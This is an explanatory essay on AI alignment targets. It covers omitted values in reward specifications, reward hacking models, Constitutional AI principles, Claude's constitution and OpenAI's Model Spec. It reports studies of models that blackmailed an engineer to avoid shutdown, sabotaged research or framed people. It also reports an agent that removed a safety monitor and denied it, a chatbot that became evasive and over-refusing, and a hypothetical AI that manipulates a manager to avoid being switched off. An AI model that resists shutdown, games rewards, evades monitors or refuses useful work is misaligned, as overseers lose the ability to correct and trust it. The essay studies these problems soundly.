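|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| No idle time left | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Care begins to suffer | 4.58 | 3 | 7.58 |
| No care beyond avoiding harm | 4.95 | 0 | 4.95 |
| Serious harm | just under 5 | −10 | −5 |

The robot does a lot of good at first. Speed can never reach 5, but the robot can always get slightly closer by giving up more care, and its reward gives it no reason to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a website where advertising revenue, good discussions, variety and community well-being all matter. Whichever two the recommendation system optimized, the sum of all four eventually fell below its starting level.

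This result depends on the assumptions. If something prevented care from falling below 3, the clinic would end at 7.58, well above where it started. And if both goods took a constant amount of resources per point and speed was worth twice as much as care, exchanging care for speed would always be an improvement, so leaving care out of the specification would do no harm.

This is the theorem behind the claim that value is fragile. Even a reward that covers 999 of 1,000 valued attributes gives no protection if the omitted one can fall far enough, so a specification with millions of bits can fail as badly as one with ten bits.

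Suppose the robot counts care but gives it the wrong weight, maximising x + by with b below its correct value of 1. If b is 0.5, the robot settles at a speed of 4.42 and care of 3.42, and well-being is 7.83 instead of 8. Even at b = 0.1, well-being is 6.40, still better than at the start. The loss grows without limit only as b approaches zero. In this clinic, specifying that care counts at all matters far more than adding the bits that would make its weight exact. Yudkowsky's examples mostly remove a whole dimension of value. The clinic example suggests that smaller errors in every dimension could be much less serious, at least where each good becomes steadily harder to increase.

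### When an incomplete target is safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions under which a partial target does no damage. One is that the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the clinic's robot has to keep care at 4, it can use only the idle staff time, and it stops at a speed of 4, which is the best possible outcome. "Change nothing else" is a short instruction, but to follow it the robot has to recognise the other attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

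Regular correction can also work. A person watches what happens and periodically gives the robot a new target or switches it off. Correction isn't enough by itself, because the robot might destroy a lot of one good for a tiny gain in another, and then the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing, the person can name the goods that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources, and small steps towards that target are sure to help. At the start, an extra unit of staff time produces eight times as much speed as care, so speed is the right target. When both reach 4, speed no longer has an advantage, and the person should stop the robot.

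With both safeguards together, the robot reaches the best possible state if each new target consists of the most beneficial and the least beneficial good at that moment and everything else stays fixed. Naming two goods out of 1,000 takes about 20 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the trade-off between them. Each target is short, but the person has to keep sending new ones, and the robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to react and must not interfere with the corrections.

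Lawyers regularly deal with a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that people often leave gaps in a contract on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill them later. The contract can be short because the court does part of the decoder's work.

A later result drops the assumption that the agent cares only about its reward. In the model of Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which its developers evaluate. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far evaluation drives its behaviour, and the remainder, 1 − λ, measures how far it has adopted the developers' own goals. If an aspect truly deserves weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as if its weight were

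λr + (1 − λ)w if developers evaluate it, and (1 − λ)w if they don't

The agent therefore tends to neglect whatever nobody evaluates, and the degree of neglect depends on λ. Suppose two aspects are equally important, only one is evaluated, at its proper weight, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ at 0.2, the unevaluated aspect gets 39 percent of the effort and total quality is less than 1 percent below its maximum. With λ at 0.9, it gets 1 percent of the effort and total quality is 23 percent below its maximum. So an omission is much less dangerous in an agent that already shares most of the values concerned.

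Wang and Huang expect omissions to multiply as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair matters, there are at least 55 things to evaluate with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. Developers who run ten checks per tool could cover everything with 10 tools but only about a fifth with 100. This assumes that each check covers one thing, but a single test of whether the whole task succeeded might cover many pairs.

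### The bits that matter under pressure

The clinic example shows how both theorems can apply to the same specification. Suppose all 10,000 training cases come from clinics with staff to spare, where seeing patients faster harms nothing else. A 100-bit specification that means "increase speed" gets every case right. The compression bound implies that it will also do well in other clinics with staff to spare, but the omission theorem implies that optimising it strongly enough will ruin a clinic where time is short.

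Adding ten bits to specify that care also counts would raise the guaranteed gap only from 0.064 to 0.067. That increase is trivial, but the longer specification scores no better on the training cases, so a method that looks for the shortest description that fits the data would leave the ten bits out. The jewel beetle's inherited description of a female has a similar omission, which did no harm until males encountered beer bottles and tried to mate with them.

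A robust specification needs the bits that determine what the agent does when it could score higher by sacrificing something people value. There may be few of these bits, and a long specification can lack them if its length comes from exact weights or details of the training cases. To check for them, developers need cases in which valued things compete. With a thousand graded cases from overstretched clinics, they could estimate the agent's average behaviour there to within about 4 points. But developers can collect such cases only for conflicts they have thought of, and a strong optimiser may find others. For those, the agent needs a general reason to leave other things alone or to ask before changing them.

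## Short principles and long rulebooks as alignment targets

Developers can try to supply such general reasons in a written alignment target, which describes the values or conduct they want training to produce. The target may be a single sentence or as long as a short book. A longer text can settle more cases in advance, but no text settles all of them, so a good target also has to affect how a model behaves in cases that neither the text nor the training covered.

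### One principle against a list

The most direct comparison of short and long targets is in Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model in place of human raters. The model reads a question, two possible answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and a chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

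The specific target had 20 principles, four for each of five things a chatbot might express: a desire for power, for survival, for copying itself or for an identity of its own, and a taste for risk. The general target was roughly "do what's best for humanity", written as nine questions, such as which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The rating model received one of these questions at a time, chosen at random. In the cleanest comparison, the two reward models were trained on the same prompts and pairs of answers, so they differed only in the principles behind the ratings.

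Kundu and colleagues tested reward models with 175 billion weights on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. The general target did slightly worse than the specific one on average, and almost as well on some sets. Its weakest result was on identity, where the harmless answer scored higher nearly 60 percent of the time, not far above chance. They suggest that a chatbot's claim to an identity has little obvious connection to the good of humanity.

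The general target carried over better to ordinary harms, such as toxic or illegal advice, which neither target named. It beat the specific target on 500 comparisons where four human raters had agreed which answer was less harmful. With a broader set of training prompts, it also beat a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The specific target became less accurate on these comparisons as the reward models grew larger and better at recognising the five traits.

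On the nine sets of questions, the general target worked only for the model with 175 billion weights, which did much better than the next size down, 52 billion. This would make sense if the principle is a pointer to a concept the model has already learned, because a smaller model may not have learned the concept well enough to apply it to something as subtle as keeping one's options open. The smaller models could already recognise ordinary harm fairly well.

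A chatbot trained on the general target and human ratings of helpfulness was nearly as helpful and harmless as one whose principles explicitly addressed ordinary harm. It also expressed less desire for power and survival. But when Kundu and colleagues left out the helpfulness ratings, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps and told people to consult experts instead. None of the nine questions is about whether an answer is useful, and further optimisation made the effects of this omission worse.

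The general target was less general than it sounds. Several of the nine questions ask whether an AI puts humanity above its own interests, which nearly describes the tested traits. The training prompts were also based on the same five traits, so they indicated where to apply the principle. The experiments measured models' stated preferences, which may differ from how they behave when they can act.

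A short principle also leaves much of the decision to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a warning from Kundu and colleagues that a model will interpret "good for humanity" according to its training data. If that data represents some views of the good better than others, the model may favour those views, and developers would find this hard to detect before release.

### Cases, reasons and stories

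More recent experiments have tested what models do instead of what they say they want, though still in fictional scenarios. Anthropic had found that in one such scenario, models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which was nearly all conversations and included no cases in which the model used tools and acted for itself. They think the model fell back in unfamiliar cases on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the training had attached good conduct to one character.

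The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of material and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Training material | Size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | about 3% |
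| More cases of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI declining to do something very similar to what the test offered, but the rate fell by only seven points. For the third row, Kutasov and colleagues used a temporary instruction to get answers that discussed ethics and values, then removed the instruction before training. The advice in the last row concerned the user's dilemma rather than the model's, so it resembled the test much less. Training on this advice produced the same result as training on the large set of test-like cases, with one twenty-eighth of the text.

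A right action can have many possible reasons. An AI that declines to sabotage a rival might respect its overseers, avoid all unusual actions, or behave well only when a scene looks like a test. If eight such explanations fit the examples equally well, stating the right one supplies 3 bits that the actions alone do not, and those bits determine what the model should do in the next case. This may also be why the quality of the explanations mattered so much. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

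The separate audits matter more than the rates in the table because they covered a wider range of conduct that the training did not imitate. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in the audits, while the small set of advice produced the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on test-like cases and almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. Developers who train on the test can therefore lose the ability to detect a problem that is still there.

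Kutasov and colleagues also tried material with no demonstrations by a chatbot. They had language models write stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. A large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This was a separate experiment with a higher starting rate, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

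Models learned the constitution more accurately from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The two versions had almost the same description length, so description length cannot explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models absorb facts most easily in the format of their pretraining data, and learn from conversations mainly how to use them. The benefits of the documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, though the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

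Other evidence is less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its final stages of training. The choice made no substantial difference on realistic tests of conversation and independent action. The bad documents did worsen behaviour in settings close to their subject matter, but that effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, which didn't teach a constitution, so the two results may be compatible, but they do show that good written examples are not enough by themselves.

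Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, when Anthropic had already applied that paper's methods to every model released since Opus 4.5. By then Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. This makes it harder to check whether a model acts on the reasons it has learned or only repeats them.

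### What developers now write

Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe Claude's constitution as a 20,000-word account of the model's values, character and ethical framework that Anthropic uses directly in training. The company published the current version in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that the constitution gives reasons for its guidance because the company thinks this makes good values more likely to take hold. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic is betting that a model trained to reason about values will be safer in unanticipated situations than one that only follows guardrails.

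OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, began closer to a rulebook. It grew from about 10 pages to 63 in early 2025, according to *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. It includes a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority, and "red lines" that rule out helping with severe harms such as acts of violence.

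In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the chain of command now comes under faithfulness to intent, and that OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style.

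The five values are headings for a long document and do not replace it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz writes that the Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He regrets that the guidance OpenAI removed as "style" included a section telling the model to love humanity. That instruction is close to one of the nine questions that Kundu and colleagues used.

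Neither text reliably describes how its company's models behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

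### Why word count is a poor measure

Length alone is enough for a rough estimate of the bits in these texts. The table assumes six characters per word, including the space, and 3,000 characters per page. The last column assumes that a good language model can compress English to about 1 bit per character.

| Target | Characters | Bits at 8 per character | Bits after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
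| "Do what is best for humanity." | 29 | 232 | about 30 |
| Names of OpenAI's five values | about 100 | 800 | about 100 |
| The nine questions about humanity | about 1,000 | 8,000 | about 1,000 |
| Claude's constitution | 120,000 | 960,000 | about 120,000 |
| Model Spec, early 2025 | 189,000 | 1.5 million | about 190,000 |

The one-sentence version comes from *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses it as a baseline for judging longer sets of rules for robots. Claude's constitution is more than 4,000 times as long, but it doesn't necessarily give a model 4,000 times as much information about what to do.

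Much of a rulebook describes what a model would have done anyway. Suppose a pretrained model given only the instruction "be a good assistant" reaches the same verdict as the constitution in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. By the entropy formula, specifying which 50 verdicts to reverse takes about 286 bits. A model with no idea of good conduct would need up to 1,000 bits. Both figures cover only those 1,000 cases, while the constitution is also meant to guide conduct in cases that nobody has listed.

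Rules can also repeat one another. *C3AI* (2025) describes a selection of 15 principles from a list of 58 that Anthropic had used earlier. The selection was meant to keep the most informative ones, but four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity. If a model already has the list, specifying which 15 were chosen takes only 45 bits, however long the principles are.

In other ways, the number of words understates how much information the model needs. "Care" is one word, but it works only by pointing to the detailed idea of caring for someone that a model has learned in pretraining.

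Kutasov and colleagues trained on 3 million tokens of advice, which come to about 96 million bits before compression, 100 times the size of the constitution. But Claude wrote that advice from the constitution, so it adds almost nothing to the description length for anyone who can rerun the process, as with AlphaZero's networks. If Claude misunderstands part of the constitution, though, the advice will repeat the mistake.

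### Where written values conflict

The most important bits in a rulebook may be the ones that decide between its principles when they conflict. Five values form 10 pairs that can conflict, and 58 principles form 1,653. A strict ranking of five values takes only 7 bits, but few people would accept one, because the slightest concern for the first value would outweigh a disaster for the second. If harm to each value can be slight, moderate or severe, each pair has nine combinations, so a table covering all 10 pairs needs 90 decisions of one bit each. Real conflicts have more than three levels of severity and often involve more than two values, but even a much longer table would be short compared with 20,000 words.

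Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that its examples seldom supply these bits. He writes that the spec's five values often conflict, but in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't help a model with difficult cases. If a reader would already have given the right answer with 99 percent probability, an example conveys about 0.014 bits. If the reader was evenly divided between two answers, it conveys 1 bit, about 70 times as much.

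The Model Spec discusses at length the conflict between following instructions only literally, which fails people in cases they didn't foresee, and privately deciding what they "really" want, which takes the decision away from them. If someone asks for help with an angry email they may later regret sending, the model should raise that possibility and then let them choose. The model still has to judge when a warning is worthwhile and when it becomes a nuisance.

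Changes that look minor can create gaps. Users can now override the instruction to control and report side effects, which they previously couldn't. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference, since users could already accept many side effects. Leaving unmentioned things alone is one of the conditions under which an incomplete target is safe, so the side-effects rule protects against omissions elsewhere in the document.

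Gaps in training can matter as much as gaps in the written specification. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the model tools during its harmlessness exercises, its conduct in the blackmail tests improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. The user requests stayed the same, and the model mainly learned from the added material that its values also apply when it has tools.

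### The case for one simple target

Some researchers would rather not rely on a long document to specify an AI's values. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that an advanced AI's only goal should be to be corrigible, which means helping the people in charge of it to find its mistakes, change it and switch it off. Seth Herd, another safety researcher, has argued for an AI that follows instructions as the person meant them and checks when it is unsure.

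Either target gives developers less to leave out and also addresses fragility. If a system reliably accepts correction, people can repair its slightly wrong ideas about fairness. But a system that pursues its own version of fairness has a reason to resist correction. Harms wants accepting correction to be the system's only goal, because any other goal it values for its own sake gives it something to protect from its overseers.

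It is also easier to check whether a model stops when told to than whether it acts fairly. A developer can tell the model to stop and have a computer record the result, but someone has to judge each case for fairness, and judges may disagree. With enough automatically graded cases, a developer can estimate accurately how often the model stops, at least in situations like those in the test.

That last condition is a serious limit. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out a plan that starts by making an AI follow instructions on "safe inputs", meaning situations in which it could not successfully go rogue. The plan also has to work on "dangerous inputs", where it could. Developers can't safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to escape their control, so even the simplest target has to transfer from safe inputs to dangerous ones.

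### What simple targets leave to the receiver

"Accept correction" is a short target only for a receiver that already understands correction. Suppose an AI manages a hospital's drug orders, and a manager is about to switch it off. The AI tells her that this will delay medicine for 40 patients. This helps her decide if it is true and she would want to know it. But if the AI chose that fact to frighten her and left out that a pharmacist could fill the orders by hand, it has manipulated her, even though every word was true. To distinguish helping from manipulating, the AI needs to know what she would consider relevant and what counts as fair persuasion. Both are part of the human values that the short target was supposed to avoid specifying.

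A pretrained model may have learned these concepts well enough for a short pointer to identify them. But "accept correction" and "appear to accept correction while anyone is checking" are similar in length, and tests on safe inputs may not show which one the model has learned. The argument that correction makes other errors repairable depends on the model having learned the first.

A system that follows instructions has a similar problem working out intent. OpenAI's revision added several pages on how GPT should use past conversations and other context to infer what people want. Such a system also needs a continuing supply of bits. Someone who types 50 instructions of 100 characters each day sends 40,000 bits a day, and would exceed the stored length of Claude's constitution in 24 days. This can be an advantage, since each instruction reflects what the person wants now, but the person has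 to notice what needs saying. An agent that acts thousands of times between instructions must use its own understanding to fill in what they leave out. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz grants that language models are good at doing what people mean, but doubts that this is a lasting solution.

The two simple targets can also conflict. In one blackmail scenario, the model had a standing instruction to serve American interests. It reasoned that it could no longer do so if it were replaced, so the best way to carry out the instruction was to blackmail an employee over his affair. After training on the advice for users, the model concluded that the company's leaders were entitled to change its purpose and that it should not resist. A system built only to follow instructions would still need a rule that people with the proper authority can cancel an earlier instruction with a later decision.

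The model would also need to know who the right people are. A 33-bit number can single out one person among eight billion, but it doesn't help the model recognise whether a message really came from that person. The new Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties among its main risks. Such manipulation could include instructions hidden in a web page the model reads. Even if the model identifies the right person, its conduct can be no better than that person's orders.

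OpenAI deals with this by dividing authority. It sets the outer limits, developers give instructions within them, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want control of AI to be concentrated among a few people or organizations. Yet only the Model Spec can set rules at the highest level, and OpenAI writes it. The red lines forbid the model to follow some orders, whoever gives them, but each red line makes the alignment target longer and adds a case in which the model must refuse someone it would normally obey.
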